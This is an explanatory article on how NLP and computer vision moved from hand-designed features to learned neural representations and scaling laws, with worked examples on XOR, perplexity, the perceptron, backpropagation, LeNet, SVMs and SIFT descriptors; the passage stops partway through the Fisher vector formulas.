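# Scaling laws and the shift from hand-engineered features to neural networks in natural language processing and computer vision

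## Features, learned representations and how performance is measured

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for interpreting images, and natural language processing (NLP) is the branch that deals with programs for handling text and speech. Both rely on machine learning, in which a programmer sets up a formula with adjustable numbers and runs a procedure that tunes those numbers on data, instead of writing out every rule for a task.

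For decades, researchers designed much of each model by hand. They decided which properties of an image or a sentence mattered, wrote code to measure them, and used learning only for a small final step. Between about 2010 and 2018, both fields moved to neural networks, which also learn what to measure during training. These networks then grew enormously. From 2017 on, researchers measured how the networks' error falls as size, data and computation increase, and found curves regular enough to fit with a short formula, called a scaling law. AI developers have since used these laws to justify ever larger training runs. How well the laws support such runs depends a good deal on which measure of performance they describe.

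### Classifiers and features

An *example* is one item of data, such as a photograph or a film review, and its *label* is the correct answer for it ("cat", "negative"). A *classifier* is a program that takes an example and outputs a label. A *feature* is a number that a program computes from the raw example and feeds to the classifier, such as how often the word "dull" occurs in the review or how strong an edge is in one patch of the photograph.

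The simplest useful classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier outputs one label if z is above zero and the other label otherwise. With two features, each example is a point on a plane, and the classifier is a straight line with one label on each side. The weights and the bias are the *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

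The usual training method is gradient descent. It starts from arbitrary parameters and measures how wrong the outputs are with a number called the *loss*. It then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through the arithmetic of a small classifier in the textbook chapter *Neural Networks*. Its weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and its bias is 0.5, so the features 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give z = 0.87. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squashes this to 0.70, which serves as the probability of the label "yes".

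Suppose the correct label is "yes". The loss, defined as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is then 0.35. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is (0.70 − 1) times the value of its feature. One step of size 1 against the slope changes the weights to about 0.35, 0.48 and 0.93 and the bias to 0.80, which raises the probability to 0.79 and lowers the loss to 0.23. Real training takes much smaller steps and averages over many examples, because a change that helps with one review may hurt with another.

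Each *unit* in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A *layer* is a set of units that all take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called *hidden* layers. The nonlinear function is essential because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear formula.

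Models with hand-engineered features and neural networks both end by applying a linear function to features of the raw input x. The older approach computes w·φ(x) + b, where people design the features φ(x) and training sets only w and b. A network with one hidden layer computes w·h(x) + b, where training also sets the parameters inside h. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a network as ordinary linear classification on features that the network itself develops. Those features, h(x), are the network's *learned representation*.

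*Representation Learning* (2012) reported that writing φ took much of the effort of applying machine learning, and considered this a weakness of the learning algorithms of the day. In vision, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), "a prominent genre of paper" presented new feature functions with better results. The alternative is representation learning, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) define as methods that take raw data and discover the representations they need. Learning features takes more data, because a network has to extract from examples the knowledge that a person would put into a hand-written feature. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend deep networks for tasks with enough data to learn features from.

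### XOR: one problem solved both ways

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the smallest problem that separates the two approaches. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

No linear classifier on the raw inputs gets all four cases right. Suppose one did, outputting 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. The input (0,0) has label 0, so b ≤ 0. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) have label 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But (1,1) has label 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. These requirements contradict each other, so no line separates the points.

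Adding one designed feature, the product x₁x₂, as a third input fixes this. The score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is then 0, 1, 1, 0 for the four cases, so a linear classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 makes no mistakes. Film reviews contain a rough analogue. "Bad" counts against a film and so does "not" ("not worth the ticket"), but "not bad" is faint praise. A classifier that only adds up scores for single words will struggle with this, and an engineer who notices the problem can add a feature for the pair.

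A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR without anyone supplying the product x₁x₂ as a feature. Jurafsky and Martin's network does this with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and an output of h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Designed feature x₁x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
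| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The column for h₂ is identical to the column for the designed feature. On these four inputs h₁ also equals x₁ + x₂, so the network computes the same score as the designed classifier. In the space of h₁ and h₂, the two inputs with label 1 both map to the point (1,0), which a straight line can now separate from the other two.

Jurafsky and Martin chose these weights by hand, but in practice a training procedure has to find them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, explain why this is harder than training a linear model. For linear units without a hidden layer, the loss as a function of the weights is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it. Hidden units add other low points, called local minima, where gradient descent might get stuck. They gave an efficient way to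 compute the gradients for hidden units, now known as backpropagation, and found in their simulations that local minima seldom mattered. They also listed earlier ways around the problem, one of which was to assume a reasonable-looking internal representation in advance, which is feature design.

With two inputs, it makes little difference whether a person supplies their product as a feature or the model learns it. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs and far more triples, and if the features are engineered by hand, someone has to decide which to include.

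### Top-5 error, loss and perplexity

Researchers train a classifier on one set of examples and measure it on another, the test set, to find out whether it has learned anything general. If test examples get into the training data, which is called contamination, the classifier looks better than it is.

The standard benchmark for images during the 2010s was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010, with 1,000 categories and more than a million images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that labelling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each picture has one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a program that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five answers per picture. *Top-5 error* is the share of test pictures for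 which none of the five matches the label. Five random answers would give an error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried counting only the first answer, and penalising confusion between a dog and a ship more than confusion between two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5.

An error rate registers right and wrong and ignores how close a wrong answer came. *Cross-entropy loss* is finer-grained, and it is the quantity in most scaling laws for language. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token of a test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute −ln p. The average over all T tokens is the loss:

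L = −(1/T) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three tokens in a text, their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and the loss is the average, 1.386. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four candidates at every step would have the same perplexity, so perplexity can be interpreted as the effective number of equally likely options for the next token. Reducing the loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by about 10%, regardless of the initial loss.

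In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with a toy language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On a text containing only "blue", though, its perplexity would be 10, compared with 3 for the first model. Confident wrong predictions increase the loss sharply, and a probability of zero on a token that does occur makes it infinite.

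Jurafsky and Martin allow comparisons of loss only between models with identical vocabularies, because a model that cuts text into shorter pieces makes more predictions, and easier ones. In *Paloma*, a benchmark for language models, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) suggest dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text as a partial remedy. The test text matters just as much, so a loss figure means little unless the text is identified. Magnusson and colleagues found that the same model could have a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it in subject. They attribute such differences partly to how the collectors had processed the files.

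Loss does not measure how useful a model is. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its base models, which are models before any task-specific training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) pointed out that these figures measure next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he was struck by how closely they track the quality the models seem to have in use.

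### Compute and power laws

The horizontal axis of a scaling plot is often computation. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *Training compute*, C, is the total number of FLOP in a training run. (FLOP per second, with a confusingly similar abbreviation, is the speed of a machine.)

For most language models, C can be estimated from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Running the network on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and computing the slopes for gradient descent takes about 4 more. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each, which took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per model. Hardware that sustained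 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need a little over ten days to train each one. The formula fails for networks that use the same parameter many times per example, as image networks often do.

A *power law* is a relation of the form L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies L by the same factor, 10⁻ᵇ. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b·log C, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. On ordinary axes the same data drop steeply and then seem to flatten, so people can disagree about whether progress has stalled depending on which plot they see.

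This invented example uses b = 0.1 and a loss that starts at 4. The last column includes a floor of 1, the *irreducible loss* E, which no amount of scale removes because text is partly unpredictable. In that column, only the loss above the floor follows the power law.

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss, pure power law | Loss with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
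| 100 | 2.52 | 2.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.19 |

Each halving of the loss in the middle column takes about a thousand times more compute (2¹⁰ = 1,024). With the floor, the line on logarithmic axes bends, and its slope changes from about −0.073 over the first tenfold step to −0.057 over the last. Over one or two tenfold steps, the bend would be hard to tell from a straight line, particularly with noisy measurements, but the two columns differ greatly when extrapolated. Subtracting E from the loss before plotting makes the line straight again, but this requires an estimate of E.

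### Two changes, often run together

The move from designed to learned features and the move from small to very large networks are separate changes. A network with only nine parameters learns its own features when trained on XOR, and a classifier that uses designed features can be trained on ever more data. But the two changes overlapped, since the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge was also large for its day. The dates are less clear-cut in language than in vision. Whitney (2026), in a set of lecture notes titled *NN Review*, dates neural language models to the 2000s and 2010s, well before they displaced the alternatives.

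| Date | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The winning ImageNet entry uses designed features and a learned classifier; top-5 error 28.2% | Before both |
| 2012 | A network with 60 million parameters, working from raw pixel values, wins with 16.4%; the best entry from another team has 26.2% | Designed to learned |
| 2013 | The vast majority of ImageNet entries use neural networks | Designed to learned |
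| 2017 | Researchers at Google introduce the transformer, the network design behind most later language models | Designed to learned |
| 2018 | Pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict a large body of general text, spreads through NLP | Designed to learned, and the start of small to very large |
| 2020 | Researchers at OpenAI fit scaling laws to the loss of language models | Small to very large |

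## From the perceptron to backpropagation and convolutional networks

Researchers were training machines to recognise images half a century before the ImageNet challenge. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, led the team that built the Mark I Perceptron, a hardware neural network funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Only its last layer could learn, and researchers did not find a practical way to train the earlier layers until the 1980s.

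### The Mark I and its learning rule

The Mark I Perceptron filled a room and had three kinds of unit, described in the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960). Four hundred *sensory units*, each with a photocell, formed a 20 × 20 grid where a camera would have its film. Each of 512 *association units* added up the signals from some of the photocells, counting some as positive and others as negative, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Eight *response units* gave the answer, each by comparing a weighted sum of its association units' signals with a threshold. The weights were the positions of 512 potentiometers (adjustable resistors), which small electric motors turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute.

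Training moved only those potentiometers. The operators set the wiring between photocells and association units beforehand on a plugboard, more or less at random, and training did not change it. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, traces the randomness to Rosenblatt's belief that the brain's fine wiring is also random, and to his wish to show that a perceptron needs no precise circuit diagram. The association units compute the fixed features φ(x), which were neither designed for a particular task nor learned by the machine.

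To correct a mistake, the operator threw a switch for each response unit that had answered wrongly, which sent current to the motors of the association units that were on. As a formula, the rule for the weight of association unit i is

new wᵢ = wᵢ + η(t − o)aᵢ

where t is the correct output (0 or 1), o is the actual output, aᵢ is 1 if the association unit is on and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. If a picture with label 1 turns on units 3, 7 and 9 and the machine answers 0, those three weights rise by η and the others stay put. After a correct answer nothing changes.

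By Rosenblatt's *convergence theorem*, if some setting of the weights classifies every training picture correctly, and every picture keeps reappearing, this rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Albert Novikoff published a short proof in 1962. In the proof, the threshold becomes one more weight, on an input that is always 1, and all inputs with label 0 have their signs flipped, so that a correct answer always means w·a > 0. By assumption there is a vector u of length 1 with u·a ≥ γ > 0 for every example a. Let R be the length of the longest example, and suppose the weights start at w = 0 with η = 1.

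Each correction adds a to w, so it raises u·w by at least γ. After M corrections, the length of w is at least Mγ. But corrections happen only when w·a ≤ 0, so each one adds at most R² to the squared length of w, which is then at most MR². Together, these bounds give Mγ ≤ R√M, so M ≤ (R/γ)². Here γ is the *margin*, the gap between the examples and the dividing line.

If no correct setting of the weights exists, they keep changing forever, and whether one exists depends on the fixed features. Rosenblatt admitted that his machine compared pictures by how much they overlapped on the grid, and he called this "weak generalisation". A square on the left and a square on the right may have no photocell in common, so training on one does not help with the other. In experiments he published in 1960, a perceptron with 500 association units distinguished squares from circles in varying positions with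 99.8% accuracy, but it was trained on 10,000 pictures. A larger one needed only 20 to distinguish the letters X and E.

*Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) likewise reported that the Mark I could learn simple graphic forms. The press had expected more, with the New York Times reporting in 1958 that the Navy was hoping for a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

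### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked which tasks satisfy the condition. They studied an idealised machine that has a grid of points that are on or off and a layer of functions that each look at some of the points. The machine compares a weighted sum of the functions' outputs with a threshold. The functions can be anything. The *order* of such a perceptron is the largest number of points that any one function looks at, and the order of a task is the smallest order of any perceptron that performs it. If the order of a task stays low however large the grid becomes, a perceptron can perform the task using functions that each look at only a few points.

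Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of points that are on is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order is the size of the whole grid, so at least one function has to look at everything. In outline:

1. Any function of k on/off points equals a weighted sum of products of at most k points. For example, "x₁ or x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. So it is enough to consider perceptrons whose functions are products.
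2. Swapping points around does not change parity. Take a perceptron that computes parity, rearrange its points in every possible way and average the weights. The average still computes parity, and now all products of the same size have the same weight.
3. If m points are on, the number of products of size j that equal 1 is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial in m of degree j. The weighted sum is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
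4. This polynomial has to be above the threshold for m = 1, 3, 5 and so on, and not above it for m = 0, 2, 4. On a grid of n points it switches sides n times, and a polynomial needs a degree of at least n to do that. So k is at least n.

XOR is the parity problem with two inputs. To compute parity over the Mark I's whole grid, a perceptron would have needed at least one association unit connected to all 400 photocells, but according to Olazaran, each unit could connect to at most 40.

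Minsky and Papert showed that the order needed to decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, also grows without limit. On a 100 × 100 grid whose edges wrap around, a perceptron for this task needs some functions that each look at many hundreds of points. One proof, by David Huffman, uses a drawing of wires and switches that is in one piece exactly when an odd number of switches is on. A low-order perceptron that detected connectedness could therefore also compute parity, which no low-order perceptron can do.

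It is easier to show that a perceptron cannot recognize connectedness when each of its functions depends only on a small disc. Take a long figure in two pieces, where a small change at either end would join the pieces but both changes together would leave two pieces again. Let s be the weighted sum minus the threshold for the original figure. No function depends on both ends, so if the left change alone adds c to s and the right change alone adds d, both together add c + d. If the perceptron classifies the original figure and the two figures with a single change correctly, then s ≤ 0, s + c > 0 and s + d > 0. So c and d are both positive, which makes s + c + d > 0, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected. The same inequalities show that no linear classifier can compute XOR.

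Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial program solves both problems easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. His reply is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a weaker defence of it as a useful machine.

The theorems leave open what networks with several trainable layers can do. For instance, a network with hidden threshold units can easily compute parity. If hidden unit i switches on when at least i points are on, then the output h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ and so on is 1 when the number of on points is odd and 0 when it is even. Each hidden unit takes input from the whole grid, as the theorem requires, but is an ordinary threshold unit.

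Researchers knew by 1961 that layers of such units could represent any on/off function, but they had no way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" on this question, adding that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem. Liu notes in *reading perceptron book* that only two chapters of their book cover learning, while eleven cover what perceptrons can represent. In a 1971 report to their funders, Minsky and Papert wrote that they believed networks with hidden layers could do little more than low-order perceptrons, which the parity network shows to be wrong.

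### How far the book caused the decline

According to the popular account, *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Minsky endorsed this account in 1981, when he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

Olazaran interviewed many of the participants in 1989, and the dates he collected do not fit this account well. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had its own learning rule for a single layer. It tried to train two layers, failed, and moved to adaptive antennas and filters in the mid-1960s. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money for its Minos machine in 1966 and turned to Shakey, a robot that planned with explicit symbols. Both groups had left the field before the book came out. Rosenblatt continued on small grants until he died in a sailing accident in 1971. A former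 official of the Office of Naval Research put the office's typical funding at 40,000 to 50,000 dollars. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules.

Minsky may have influenced even the early departures, because his arguments circulated long before 1969. He had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, published some of his criticisms in 1961 and advised the Stanford Research Institute as a consultant. Olazaran argues that the book gave a final push to a field already in crisis. In his view, the theorems did not compel anyone to abandon multilayer networks, and people concluded that they should because symbolic AI by then had the funding, the digital computers and the successes.

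In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert argued instead that the research had waned because of its own problems, above all because nobody had found a better method than Rosenblatt's rule for *credit assignment* (working out which inner weights contributed to an error). In *One AI or Many?*, an essay from the same year, Papert retold the dispute as a version of Snow White in which people take the book as proof that neural networks are dead, although it had shown much less.

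Widrow's testimony supports the point about credit assignment. He said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers, and that this failure was, if anything, why he stopped. The lack of a training method probably explains why researchers left before 1969 better than *Perceptrons* does. The book may better explain why so few newcomers arrived in the 1970s. These are memories from twenty years later, though, and most of the people Olazaran spoke to had taken a side.

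### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct output for every unit it adjusts, but the training data don't provide one for hidden units. Gradient descent doesn't work with threshold units either, because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change a unit's output, so the slope of the error is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation works with units whose output varies continuously. It uses the chain rule to calculate the slope of the error for each hidden weight, working from the output towards the input.

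Suppose a network has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The correct label is "yes", and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to "yes".

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 | h₁ = 1 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 1 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 | h₂ = 0.5 |
| Output | 1 × h₁ − 2 × h₂ | z = 0, so p = 0.5 |
| Slope of the loss at z | p − 1 | −0.5 |
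| Slopes for the two output weights | −0.5 × h₁ and −0.5 × h₂ | −0.5 and −0.25 |
| Slopes at h₁ and h₂ | −0.5 × 1 and −0.5 × (−2) | −0.5 and 1 |
| Slopes for the weights into h₁ | −0.5 × x₁ and −0.5 × x₂ | −0.5 and −1 |
| Slopes for the weights into h₂ | 1 × x₁ and 1 × x₂ | 1 and 2 |

The sixth row shows the step that solves the credit assignment problem. The slope at the output passes back to each hidden unit in proportion to the weight that connects them. Unit 2 has a weight of −2, so its activity pushed the answer in the wrong direction and its slope is positive. A ReLU unit that is off passes nothing back. If every weight then moves by 0.05 times its slope in the direction that lowers the loss, the hidden values become 1.125 and 0.25, z rises to about 0.66, and p rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.42.

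Backpropagation calculates the slope of the error with respect to every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much arithmetic as three runs of the network. Changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would also estimate these slopes, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs per example.

Several people had the idea of backpropagation before it caught on. Control engineers used related calculations in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis as a way to track rounding errors in long computations. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, wanted to apply it to neural networks. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in about 1970 and argued that real neurons do not simply switch on and off, but that Minsky found it unpromising.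 Minsky also remembered the idea, and said he had considered it impractical because such procedures usually get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee did not think a learning method for multilayer perceptrons was enough for a doctorate, so his 1974 thesis applied the method to forecasting in political science instead.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams brought the method to a wide audience in the mid-1980s. In *Learning Internal Representations*, the 1986 book version of their report, they praised Minsky and Papert's analysis of networks without hidden units but called their pessimism about multilayer learning "misplaced". Papert answered that the demonstrations were tiny and that nobody had shown the method would keep working at a realistic size. He also thought anyone could have run the demonstrations on the computers of 1970.

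In the epilogue they added to their book in 1988, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that homogeneous networks (one uniform structure with one learning rule) trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. They expected gradient descent to get stuck in local minima, weights to become extremely large, and training to become impossibly slow. They also held that no general learning method could be practical without a general theory of how such networks work, and that no such theory existed. In their view, a large problem consists of many small ones that need different methods, so a capable mind has to be a society of many specialised programs.

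The forecast was wrong, since today's large language models are fairly homogeneous networks with billions of parameters, trained by gradient descent. It was reasonable in 1988, though, because large networks had never been tested. The theory was still missing decades later, but engineers managed to scale the networks without it.

### Convolution

A network trained with backpropagation can still generalise poorly. In a *fully connected* network, each hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel, so the weights that learn to detect a stroke in one corner do not help detect the same stroke elsewhere. The network has to learn the stroke separately at each position, which takes many examples.

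A *convolution* uses the same small set of weights at every position. For example, the two-weight filter (−1, +1) can slide along a strip of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying each pair of neighboring pixels by the weights and adding the products gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The filter responds only at the edge between dark and bright, and if the edge moves one pixel to the right, so does the response. For images, the filter is a small square, say 5 × 5, and the grid of its responses is a *feature map*. A *pooling* or subsampling layer then shrinks the map, for instance by averaging blocks of 2 × 2, so that small shifts in position matter less.

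The design of convolutional networks goes back to studies of the visual cortex by the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found some cells that respond to edges in particular places and others that still respond when the edge moves slightly. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network with alternating layers modeled on the two kinds of cell, but he did not train it by backpropagation. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network on digits from handwritten postal codes. Their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate parameters, and it misread 5% of the test digits.

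LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner described in 1998, takes a 32 × 32 image and applies six 5 × 5 filters. Including one bias per filter, this layer has 156 parameters, whereas a fully connected layer with as many outputs would need about 4.8 million. Next come subsampling, sixteen more filters, more subsampling and a few fully connected layers, the last of which has ten outputs, one for each digit. The whole network has about 60,000 parameters. The filters are learned in training, but people chose to make them small and to apply the same ones across the whole image, which assumes that a stroke should be detected the same way wherever it appears.

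The 1998 comparison used 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits from the MNIST collection.

| Method | What people supplied | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on pixels | Nothing | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours on pixels | A standard distance measure | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | The layer sizes | 4.7% |
| Quadratic classifier on 40 summary features | A fixed feature formula and all products of pairs | 3.3% |
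| Nearest neighbours with tangent distance | A distance that ignores small shifts, rotations and similar changes | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | Convolution and subsampling | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies of the training digits | The same, plus the distortions | 0.8% |
| Virtual support vector machine | A kernel, plus shifted copies of some digits | 0.8% |

The convolutional network easily beat the methods with simple features, while the fully connected network, which also learns its features, did worse than one of them. But the best rivals with built-in knowledge came very close to the convolutional network. The difference between error rates of 0.95% and 0.8% is 15 digits out of 10,000. LeNet's clearest advantage was speed, since it needed about 400,000 multiplications per digit and the virtual support vector machine needed 28 million. Banks used a system based on these networks to read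 millions of cheques a day.

### Why support vector machines won the next round

Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed the *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier, in the early 1990s, also at Bell Labs. Of all the lines that separate the training examples, it picks the one with the largest margin, the same quantity that appears in Novikoff's proof. Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first line that works, even if that line almost touches an example. When no line separates the examples, a version of the SVM allows some violations but penalizes them.

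SVMs can learn boundaries that aren't straight lines by using a *kernel*, a formula that compares two examples as if they had many more features. For two inputs, (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² equals x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂². This is the same result as computing the features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂² for each example, multiplying the matching features and adding the products. The comparison therefore includes the product x₁x₂, which solves XOR, without computing it separately. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the same kernel covers all 50 million or so word pairs using about 10,000 multiplications. But the kernel is a fixed formula, so SVMs still belong with the older approach of hand-engineered features.

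Most researchers in the 1990s and 2000s had good reasons to prefer support vector machines (SVMs). The SVM training problem has a single minimum, so two people with the same data and settings get the same classifier. A neural network's result depended on its random starting weights, step size and layer sizes, and getting good results took experience that was hard to pass on. The theory of margins also partly explained why an SVM could use a huge number of features without memorising its examples, and neural networks had no comparable theory. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on a server processor of the time, and it was not clearly more accurate than SVMs on MNIST.

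Labelled data were also scarce, which favoured kernels and designed features. Vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy dataset, and the more realistic collections they used, such as Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC, had too few labelled images to train a large network. A small group that included Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber kept working on neural networks, and in the 2000s put much of its effort into learning from unlabelled data. Researchers joked at the time that having "neural networks" in the title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a conference that neural network researchers had founded.

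## Computer vision: from designed image descriptors to AlexNet

While neural networks were out of favour, most vision researchers worked on better features. By about 2010 they shared a method for naming the object in a photograph. A program measured the directions of edges in thousands of small patches, summarised them in one long list of numbers, and passed the list to a linear classifier. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, describes one of the strongest versions in enough detail to follow a single photograph, say of a leopard, through it.

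### From pixels to edge directions

The program shrinks the photograph to about 100,000 pixels and cuts out a 24 × 24 patch every four pixels. It repeats this at five scales, which gives about 10,000 overlapping patches. For each patch it computes a *descriptor*, a short list of numbers. The best-known descriptor is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe developed to find the same point in two photographs. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, still teaches it for that purpose.

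SIFT divides a patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells. At each pixel, it subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour to get gx, and the brightness above from the brightness below to get gy. The strength of the change is √(gx² + gy²), and its direction is the angle whose tangent is gy/gx. For example, if the left and right neighbours have brightness 50 and 90, and the ones above and below have 60 and 90, then gx = 40, gy = 30, the strength is 50 and the direction is 37°.

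Each cell has eight bins for directions 45° apart. A pixel divides its strength between the two nearest bins according to how close they are, so this one adds 41 to the 45° bin and 9 to the 0° bin. A simplified cell with only four pixels would work out like this:

| Pixel | gx | gy | Strength | Direction | Added to 0° bin | Added to 45° bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 37° | 9 | 41 |
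| 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0° | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 45° | 0 | 28 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 39 | 69 |

The cell's eight numbers are 39, 69 and six zeros, so brightness rises mostly towards the lower right. Sixteen cells give 128 numbers for the patch. The program divides each number by the square root of the sum of all their squares. Doubling the photograph's contrast doubles every gx and gy, and the division cancels this. Brightening every pixel by the same amount has no effect, because gx and gy are differences. The program then caps each number at 0.2, so that a few harsh highlights cannot dominate, and repeats the division with a new sum. Lowe chose the cap and the 4 × 4 layout by experiment, and found that adding more cells or directions sometimes made matching worse.

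In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used the same kind of histogram to find pedestrians. Their descriptor, HOG, divides a window of 64 × 128 pixels into cells of 8 × 8 pixels, records a histogram of nine gradient directions for each cell, and normalises contrast within overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 cells. This produces 3,780 numbers per window (15 × 7 block positions × 4 cells × 9 directions), according to the University of Maryland lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*. Dalal and Triggs varied every step and found that good results needed fine-scale gradients, many directions, fairly coarse cells and careful contrast normalisation.

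### From patches to one list of numbers

A classifier needs a list of fixed length in which each position always means the same thing, and 10,000 loose patches do not form such a list. The standard solution was the *bag of visual words*. A clustering algorithm sorts descriptors from many training images into groups, and the centre of each group becomes a "visual word". The program assigns each patch of a new photograph to the nearest word and counts the words, as one might count the words in a film review. The counts do not record where the patches were or how each patch differed from its word.

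The *Fisher vector* keeps some of that difference. Its vocabulary is a set of bell curves (Gaussians), each with a share w of all patches and a mean μ and spread σ for every number in the descriptor. For each Gaussian and each descriptor number x, it contains two values, summed over the T patches in the image:

G₁ = (1/(T√w)) · Σ γ(x − μ)/σ

G₂ = (1/(T√w)) · Σ γ[(x − μ)²/σ² − 1]/√2

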